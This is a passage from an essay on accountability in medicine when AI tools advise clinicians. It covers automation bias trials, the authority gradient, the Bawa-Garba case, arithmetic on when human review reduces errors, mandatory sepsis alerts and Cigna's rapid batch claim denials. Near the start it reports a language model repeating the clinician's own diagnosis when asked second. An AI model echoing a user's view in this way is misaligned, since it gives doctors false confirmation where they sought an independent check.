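Shared advice also makes colleagues agree more. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance. Yet in the 86 instances where most of them disagreed with the AI, they were right 76 times. A consultant who hears that two colleagues agree should therefore ask whether both looked at the AI's answer first.

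The software's answer may also be influenced by the clinician's. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A junior doctor who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back.

An AI and a human can read each mammogram independently, with other people settling their disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from two London centres, using an AI system made by Google. The AI and one human did about as well as two humans. They caught 49.2% of cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, against 48.0% for two humans, and correctly cleared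 slightly more healthy women. Ordinary readings halved, but 53% more disagreements or recalls needed a joint decision.

The people making those joint decisions overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. The researchers could compare the AI's marks with the cancer's known location in 84 of these cases. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so rejecting its advice was understandable. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly, but the people with the final say did not accept this independent second opinion.

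### The authority gradient

A nurse who notices a dangerous dose can do little unless a doctor listens, and may be afraid to say anything. The authority gradient is the difference in rank that makes a junior person reluctant to question a senior one. In a classic 1966 experiment, Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses at work and order an excessive dose of a made-up drug. According to a Macmillan textbook, 21 of the 22 nurses would have given it.

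Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that when researchers asked other nurses what they would do, 31 of 33 said they would refuse the order. The nurses who complied explained afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone, against the rules, and became seriously annoyed if nurses did not obey. About half of them had noticed that the dose was too high. Better labels or training might have helped those who did not notice, but the rest already had the information they needed to refuse.

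Rank and Jacobson tried to replicate the study in 1977 with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses obeyed the doctor, according to notes on the student site Get Revising. The researchers believed that knowing the effects of an overdose made it easier for nurses to justify defying the doctor, according to Simply Psychology. Because they changed both the drug and the chance to consult, we can't tell from their result which change mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the studies.

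Knowing that gentamicin harms the kidneys would let the nurse give the doctor a specific reason to reconsider the order, and a colleague at the next bed could confirm that the dose looks wrong. A nurse alone at night with an unfamiliar drug is more like the nurses in Hofling's experiment, especially if software also seems to support the doctor's order.

### Software as an ally or a second authority

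Software advice could help a junior challenge a senior because it supplies a reason that doesn't depend on the junior's reputation. It is easier to tell a consultant that the sepsis alert has gone off twice than to tell them they are wrong. The consultant also has to consider how dismissing the alert would look afterwards.

Some evidence from breast screening suggests this. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus panels in a Swedish trial recalled 14.2% of women for further tests when only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram, and 38.6% when the AI had flagged it too. The panels recalled only 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, although 22% of those recalled turned out to have cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from only one radiologist.

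The AI's support may therefore help a lone radiologist persuade colleagues. But mammograms that both the AI and the radiologist flagged were probably more suspicious, which would also lead to more recalls. The figures do not show whether the lone radiologist was junior to the rest of the panel, so they are only indirect evidence about rank.

Other experiments suggest that people treat software as a second authority. In Dratsch's study, the least experienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of the label. If juniors treat software much as they treat a colleague, a junior who disagrees with both the consultant and the program has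 two opinions to argue against.

Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether the software agrees with the consultant. A junior can cite an alert that contradicts the consultant, but will find it harder to disagree when a drafted order matches the consultant's plan. A nurse whose employer forbids departing from an alert (discussed in a later section) is even less free to object.

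### The Bawa-Garba case

In 2011 a boy died in Leicester after several of these checks failed on the same day, and a jury later convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the junior doctor who had treated him. The Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba -v- GMC* (2018) sets out the facts. A computer failure had delayed the information she needed, though no program had advised her.

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at the Leicester Royal Infirmary limp and unresponsive on the morning of 18 February. He had pneumonia, which had led to sepsis, but Bawa-Garba first treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration. She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting since her return. She was covering the children's assessment unit, the emergency department and the ward.

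She ordered blood tests at about 10:45 a.m. but, because of the computer failure, did not get the results until about 4:15 p.m. An X-ray from midday would have confirmed pneumonia, but she did not look at it until 3 p.m. She then prescribed antibiotics, which the nurses gave an hour later. According to her defence, the nurse looking after Jack, Isabel Amaro, had not told her about his high temperature and had switched off his oxygen monitor without saying so.

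The senior consultant, Stephen O'Riordan, arrived for the handover at 4:30. Bawa-Garba told him about the pneumonia and a high result on a blood test for inflammation, but said that Jack was much better and "bouncing about". She spoke to O'Riordan again at 6:30 and raised no concerns. Jack died at 9:20 that evening.

Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her, but reviewed that decision after the inquest. They then charged her, Amaro and the ward sister with manslaughter by gross negligence. In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba and Amaro and acquitted the sister. Bawa-Garba received a two-year suspended prison sentence.

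The case for the conviction was serious. When Jack arrived, he was breathless, had cold hands and feet and showed other signs of septic shock. The prosecution's evidence was that any competent junior doctor would have recognised shock from these signs, his history and the first blood results. The computer failure does not explain what happened after 4:15, when Bawa-Garba had results that pointed to infection and organ failure. She could have asked the consultant for help at 4:30. The jury heard about the computer failure and the nursing shortage, and the judge told them that the prosecution had to prove that her conduct was "truly exceptionally bad". In 2016 the Court of Appeal refused her permission to challenge the conviction.

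Critics could point out that the trial examined three members of staff more closely than the hospital that employed them. The judge said that the trial could explore the wider problems only to a limited extent, and that there might be some force in the comment that others shared her responsibility. A defence expert had testified that the symptoms were subtle and septic shock was difficult to diagnose. The hospital trust's own investigation found failings by nurses and consultants, staff shortages and poor handovers. It also found that the computer failure had left abnormal results unhighlighted, and that the unit had no automatic trigger for a consultant's review.

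Without an automatic review, Jack's safety depended on the junior doctor realising that she needed help. The sentencing judge thought that his apparent improvement had falsely reassured her, so the authority gradient may have played no part. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient is in danger won't call even an approachable consultant. A rule requiring a consultant to see every child with abnormal blood results might have caught her mistake.

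The courts disagreed about how much the hospital's failings should count in her favour. In June 2017 a disciplinary tribunal suspended her for a year, partly because her mistakes happened "in the context of wider failings". It also found that she had corrected the gaps in her skills and was now a low risk to patients. The General Medical Council appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register. It reasoned that the hospital's failings could not make her own less serious than the jury had found. In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension.

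Holding Bawa-Garba accountable was fair, because she had missed serious warning signs and could have asked for help. She had more control than the operators in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. But she did not control the staffing or the computers, and the criminal blame fell on her and a nurse. Taylor and Reynolds, in *Tragedy heaped upon tragedy*, describe an uproar among doctors and a vote of no confidence in their regulator. New Law Journal (2018) reported that thousands of doctors supported her because they felt that her treatment would discourage others from being honest about their mistakes. Morbidity and mortality conferences would then lose what they most need from a doctor, an honest account of why the decision seemed right at the time.

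## When the accountable person cannot tell whether the advice is wrong

Bawa-Garba had the warning signs of septic shock in front of her and did not recognise them. A doctor who reviews software advice can fail in the same way, by accepting a recommendation that the patient's condition contradicts. The doctor can also reject correct advice, and a reviewer who does this often can leave patients worse off than the software would have done alone.

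### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of cases in which the software is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × s

We can account for some errors being worse than others by multiplying the left side by the average harm of the errors the reviewer corrects, and the right side by the average harm of those the reviewer introduces.

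Suppose software advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. The reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which is 20, but also overrides 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, which is 38. That leaves 68 errors, 18 more than if nobody had reviewed the advice. The table repeats the calculation with better software and with a better reviewer, rounded to whole cases.

| Software errors per 1,000 | Share of errors corrected | Share of correct advice spoiled | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
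|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 10 | 40% | 4% | 4 | 40 | 46 |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 12 |

As software improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more good advice to override by mistake. If the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is wrong in 10, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The weaker reviewer is 10 times as likely and the better one 80 times, so the weaker reviewer does harm at both error rates and the better one does slight harm at the lower rate.

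With the weaker reviewer, better software reduces the total from 68 errors to 46, but 40 of the 46 are now the reviewer's own. A hospital could easily miss this because the lower total looks like progress. The reviewer is unlikely to notice either, because doctors often never learn how an override turned out.

In the first row, review is still worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrects would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as each one the reviewer introduces. That could be true of a doctor whose corrections are mostly of missed sepsis cases and whose introduced errors are mostly needless courses of antibiotics. In the second row, the corrected errors would have to be about ten times as harmful.

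The calculation also treats the reviewer's rates as fixed, although they vary. The errors that better software still makes may be hard for people to spot too, so reviewers would correct a smaller share of them. But reviewers who come to trust the software may also wrongly override less of its good advice.

A hospital can make review more likely to reduce errors by choosing which cases to review. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors fall among the 100 recommendations that the software rates as least certain. If the weaker reviewer sees only those 100 and performs as before, they correct 12 errors and introduce about three, and the total falls from 50 to about 41. This works only if the software's uncertainty is a reasonable guide to its mistakes.

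In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own.

### Automation bias in clinicians

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably catch each other's mistakes. It also describes the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people reject the software's advice. Algorithm aversion raises the share of good advice that reviewers wrongly override.

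Clinicians deferred to machines long before the current wave of AI. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of automated readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammography experiment from the previous section. Before the test, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 24.8% of the time, much closer to the beginners' 19.8% than to the very experienced radiologists' 45.5%.

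By the same figures, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but also departed from 17.7% of the right ones. In a set of 40 suggestions, 12 of them wrong, they would correct five or six and change about five right ones to wrong ones, which is hardly better than accepting every suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists would correct two or three and introduce about six errors, which is worse than accepting every suggestion.

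Real screening software is wrong far less often than the suggestions in this experiment were, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists follow bad advice at work. It also compared readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to read anyway.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times as much.

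Later trials found a similar problem with language models, even among doctors trained to question them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), the trial mentioned in the previous section, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour AI course. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added serious errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

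The loss is averaged over all six cases, so it was probably about twice as large on the three with errors. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Doctors without the course might have done even worse.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) distinguishes following bad advice from making the same mistake independently. In this trial, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them in only some of the consultations.

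When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of consultations where they could not. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be doctors and software making the same mistake independently. The study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the remaining difference.

The AI also helped the doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

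Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans than it had in mammography. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as normal without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as normal both times. There were only 30 readings in each group. Experience may have helped more here because a specialist can more easily dismiss a false mark on an artery than dispute the AI's category for a whole mammogram.

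Clinicians cannot rely on their confidence to warn them that the software is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the software on, though that result was borderline, and their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right.

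### Where clinicians do better with AI

The largest trials are much more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. It caught 80.5% of all the cancers that appeared before the next screening, compared with 73.8%, without raising more false alarms.

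In a trial of 685 colonoscopies described in the same review, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious areas and in 40.4% when it did not. The software cannot do a colonoscopy by itself, so the doctor and the software together did better than either could alone.

Trials often leave out the comparison with software working alone, which can do better than the doctors who use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors worked through up to six complex written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors with access to it had a median score of 76% and those with only the usual reference tools 74%.

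*Augmentation or erosion* suggests that this depends on how hard the advice is to check. A doctor can inspect a highlighted patch of bowel in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, although nobody has tested it directly. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial may also have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

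People can improve on software if they know when to disagree with it. In the study of children's fractures from the previous section, overruling the AI whenever most of the radiologists disagreed with it would have corrected 76 errors and introduced at most ten.

### Four reasons a reviewer may not know

A family doctor who uses software to assess a mole may never have learned to assess one as a dermatologist would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, whereas 223 dermatologists in an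 earlier study relied little on AI. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

Non-specialists can also gain the most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports that emergency doctors improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung with AI. Forbidding them to use specialist software would therefore harm patients. A generalist can reasonably answer for checking that the software was meant for this kind of patient and for deciding whether to refer the patient to a specialist, but not for the specialist judgement.

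A trainee may never learn to do the task without software. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) warns that trainees who treat language models as "answer engines" may not learn to generate and revise diagnoses themselves. What they learn from the model may also be incomplete. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a study in which experts judged only 56.0% of GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases to be sufficient.

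In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of doctors were concerned about loss of skill, and the concern was greatest among those in their first ten years of practice (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). There is still little evidence about beginners. A trainee who never developed a skill will show no decline in performance, so a hospital would have to test trainees without the software to detect the problem.

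An expert's skill may instead fade through lack of use. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. They may have searched less carefully once they were used to the software pointing things out. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in which patients had unassisted colonoscopies could also explain the fall.

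A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
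|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors did better only while they had the software, which suggests it helped them without teaching them much. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial cannot show what happens to people who train with AI from the start.

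The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but does not rule out a smaller one. Only six of the doctors were experienced, and the software did not improve their detection, so they may never have relied on it, but in the Polish centres AI had become part of routine practice. A hospital could check for skill loss among its own doctors by having them do some procedures without AI every year and comparing the results.

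Finally, a competent expert may be unable to judge advice because the necessary information is hidden. The Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. A nurse might have noticed the false alarms, but nobody on a ward sees when an alert is missing.

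Another American program, which chose patients for extra care, had a flaw that even good data about one patient would not have exposed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it used past health spending to represent how ill people were. Less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the program gave Black patients lower priority than they needed. A doctor reading a low score could not tell that it predicted spending rather than illness. When the researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the proportion of patients selected for extra help who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

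More training for the doctor would not have solved either problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who checks a single output from those who monitor the system over many cases, and only the monitors could have found these faults. An inquiry into why nobody noticed should therefore start with whoever had the combined results or could have collected them.

### Explanations and warnings

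Showing reviewers the reasons for advice may not help them tell whether it is wrong. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested a common kind of explanation, which marks the parts of an X-ray behind a model's prediction. A biased model lowered reviewers' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of later work, describes a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding image explanations raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Explanations like these are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A doctor may find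 one persuasive without learning whether the prediction is right.

Written reasoning from a language model gives the doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone and others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, while the other two forms did not clearly help.

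The data from Spitzer and colleagues give only weak support for their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about the same as those who saw a bare diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

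The ranked list had a clearer effect, and a bad one. Radiologists who saw it adopted a wrong first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. The list may have looked so thorough that they stopped thinking of other possibilities, even though a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors open-minded.

Telling doctors when to doubt the software's advice may work better than explaining every answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

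The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models, so it gave the doctors a second opinion they did not have to work out themselves. It would help least when all the models make the same mistake, which is when the doctor most needs a warning. The trial cannot separate the benefit of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to Medical Xpress (2023). His experiment did not test this, and the evidence described earlier is mixed. Feeling accountable can make a doctor check more carefully, but it does not give the doctor a missing skill or access to a hidden input.

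### When the software is better than the expert

GPT-4's score of 92% suggests that software alone may do better than a doctor using it. If so, patients might be safer if the doctor simply accepted its advice. Newer models have replaced GPT-4 since that trial, so the software's lead on written cases may well have grown.

On one view, a doctor who cannot tell whether the software is wrong should defer to it. Overriding it adds more risk on average than it removes, and few patients would accept a greater chance of a wrong diagnosis so that their doctor could stay in charge. A trial of 900 people with diabetes tested this approach on a narrow task, using software to screen for retinal damage without a specialist checking the images. The software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The people who chose the software, tested it and decided that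 missing one case in eight was acceptable should explain any missed case, and nobody could sensibly blame the clinic nurse for it.

Much of the argument for deferring to software relies on written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. On a ward, the software depends on whoever collects those facts. The software's average performance also hides groups of patients for whom it does badly. If doctors always defer, they may lose the ability to notice when the software starts to fail.

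On the alternative view, the doctor should check the inputs, the patient's circumstances and what the patient wants, rather than repeat the software's analysis. In the gentamicin example from the previous section, the software used a kidney test from before the operation. A doctor can notice that the test is old even though the software might calculate doses better than any doctor. A patient may also refuse the treatment most likely to prolong life because they would rather spend the time at home. Respecting that choice does not turn a correct recommendation into a mistake, because the software assessed which treatment would prolong life, not what the patient wanted.

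This view is more attractive, but doctors can nearly always find something unusual about a patient, and each exception is another chance to override good advice. The junior doctor on the ward might dismiss the sepsis alert because the patient looks well, which is information the software lacks. But the software may have detected a decline before anyone could see it.

A hospital could handle this by recording the reason for each override and later counting how often overrides of each kind were right. If doctors who cite an out-of-date test are right nine times in ten, and those who cite a general impression only twice in ten, the hospital should encourage the first kind of override and question the second. Without these figures, it can only guess how much freedom to give its doctors. Doctors have a reason to defer in either case, whether or not deferring helps the patient, because of how mock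 jurors treated radiologists who contradicted a correct flag.

The two views also differ on what counts as a good explanation from the doctor. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, Sokol, whose opinion article reported the first NHS negligence claims to name AI, recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting advice on grounds other than that the software produced it. This requirement is too strict if the software is better than the doctor, just as it would be for a blood result from a well-maintained analyser.

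A doctor who defers to software can still explain why it was reasonable to trust this program for this patient. The explanation would cover how well the program had performed on similar patients, whether its inputs were current, and who was monitoring it. A court or an inquiry can question all of that. But the doctor can give this explanation only if the hospital has collected the information and passed it on. If it has not, the doctor cannot usefully explain why the advice was wrong, and the inquiry should question the hospital.

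## When the accountable person cannot act on their own judgement

Some doctors and nurses can see that the advice is wrong and still cannot depart from it, yet they remain accountable for the result.

### Obstacles to overriding the advice

The simplest obstacle is a lack of permission. A nurse told Coda Story, an online news outlet, how a hospital took the decision about staffing needs away from its nurses. They used to fill in a questionnaire about each patient, including how many medicines the patient needed and whether any went through a drip. The answers classed the patient as low, medium or high need, and the nurses worked out staffing from that. The hospital then bought an AI program that used patients' notes instead, and announced it by email without consulting the nurses or their unions. A nurse who thinks the program has underestimated how much care patients need is still accountable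 for that care.

Elsewhere the accountable person may override the software, but only with a superior's approval. If the hospital in the ward example let only the consultant cancel the response to a sepsis alert, the junior doctor would have to wake the consultant to override the software, but could follow it without calling anyone. The nurses in Hofling's study mostly obeyed a doctor even when the hospital's rules supported a refusal, so few juniors are likely to press hard for an exception.

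Lack of time can have the same effect as a ban on overriding the software. Suppose a reviewer must decide 300 cases in an eight-hour day, and needs one minute to accept the software's advice and ten minutes to override it. The reviewer can override the advice in at most 20 cases. If the software is wrong in 40, at least half of its errors will go uncorrected, even if the reviewer recognises each one immediately.

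Some managers set targets for how often, or how far, staff may depart from the software's advice. Good and bad overrides count equally against such a target, and staff will override only the software's most obvious mistakes.

Discipline gives staff a personal reason not to disagree with the software. A nurse who is 90% sure that an alert is false has a one in ten chance of being wrong if she overrides it. If her employer punishes wrong overrides but never punishes staff for following a wrong alert, the safe choice for her is to follow it.

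### Nurses and mandatory alerts

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described such a conflict to the Wall Street Journal in June 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises the story, an alert flagged one of her patients as having sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because it did not account for the patient's leukaemia. Leukaemia changes the white blood cell count, which many sepsis alerts use as a sign of infection. But the hospital's rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the software flagged a patient, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it. The story also raised the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses who override an alert and turn out to be wrong.

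A hospital can defend this rule because missing a case of sepsis usually does far more harm than giving needless tests or antibiotics. Asking a doctor to approve an override also adds a second opinion. Its value depends on whether the doctor answers quickly and learns about the leukaemia. If a busy doctor says "just follow the protocol" without considering the case, the rule has only added a delay.

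The rule is also more burdensome when the software raises many false alarms. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false in the independent test described earlier. A nurse who had to complete a protocol after every alert would complete it unnecessarily about seven times for each patient who had sepsis, while her other patients waited. Beebe, quoted in McGraw Hill's *Nurses Say AI Isn't Ready to Replace Human Workers* (2025), also complained about this burden: "You're getting all these distracting alerts that may or may not mean something."

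National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has made the same complaint more generally. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Castillo (2023) told the Senate on the union's behalf that AI and similar technologies were already affecting its members, most of whom work in acute care hospitals. 404 Media quotes the union's statement that AI was "limiting the use of nurses' professional judgment" and putting patients and nurses at risk. The union has other reasons to oppose the technology, since nurses expect hospitals to use it to assign each nurse more patients. Its statement and Beebe's account are good evidence that some nurses work under such constraints, but weak evidence of how many do.

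The dispute has continued. Scientific American reports that nurses in California and New York City have held demonstrations in the past two years, and that many nurses are increasingly wary of unvalidated tools. Some hospital leaders accept part of the criticism. Anaeze Offodile, chief strategy officer at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, told the magazine that faulty algorithms and poor implementation had stalled some projects.

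The same article describes ChatEHR, a tool at Stanford Medicine that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records. One physician said it had found critical information that helped a team diagnose a cancer patient. Clinicians choose when to consult a tool like this and can ignore an answer that makes no sense. Beebe had no such choice with the sepsis alert, so nurses can reasonably object to the alert and still welcome ChatEHR.

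Penn Today's *When AI overrules the nurses caring for you* quotes Kenrick Cato, of the University of Pennsylvania's nursing school, who sided with the nurses. He said that AI should support the expert, and that "there are lots of things an algorithm can't see in a clinical setting." That is a good reason to let a nurse question an alert, but not to let any nurse cancel one alone. When a nurse disagrees with an alert, the hospital could require a doctor to see the patient within a few minutes, and have staff start only the harmless parts of the protocol in the meantime.

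Compulsory alerts may also affect how nurses think. In the opinion piece *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, the nursing academics Nogueira and Gleason argue that nurses' loss of confidence in their own judgement is dangerous. They may be right, because a nurse who has to follow an alert regardless has less reason to work out whether it is correct.

### Cigna's claim reviews

American health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Many states require one of these doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. The report relied on internal company records and interviews with former staff.

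Cigna called the system PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company kept a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would cover each one. An algorithm compared claims with the list and picked out those that did not match. A medical director then rejected these in batches with an electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds.

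Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over those two months. Every month, the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

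The system was partly meant to avoid that work. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, told ProPublica that making doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. Rejecting a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 the company estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

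Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews do not stop anyone from receiving care, because they happen after treatment. It repeatedly declined to explain further.

The records do not show how many of the rejections were wrong. Some were probably right, since a test that does not match the diagnosis may well be unnecessary. But if ProPublica's account is accurate, the doctors could not tell the right rejections from the wrong ones. A doctor who suspected a mistake would have had to stop and open the file, and the scorecard rewarded speed. The doctor's signature satisfied a rule that requires medical judgement, although the doctor had no time to exercise it.

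According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, accusing it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state regulations require. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Their allegations remain unproven.

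### The nH Predict lawsuit

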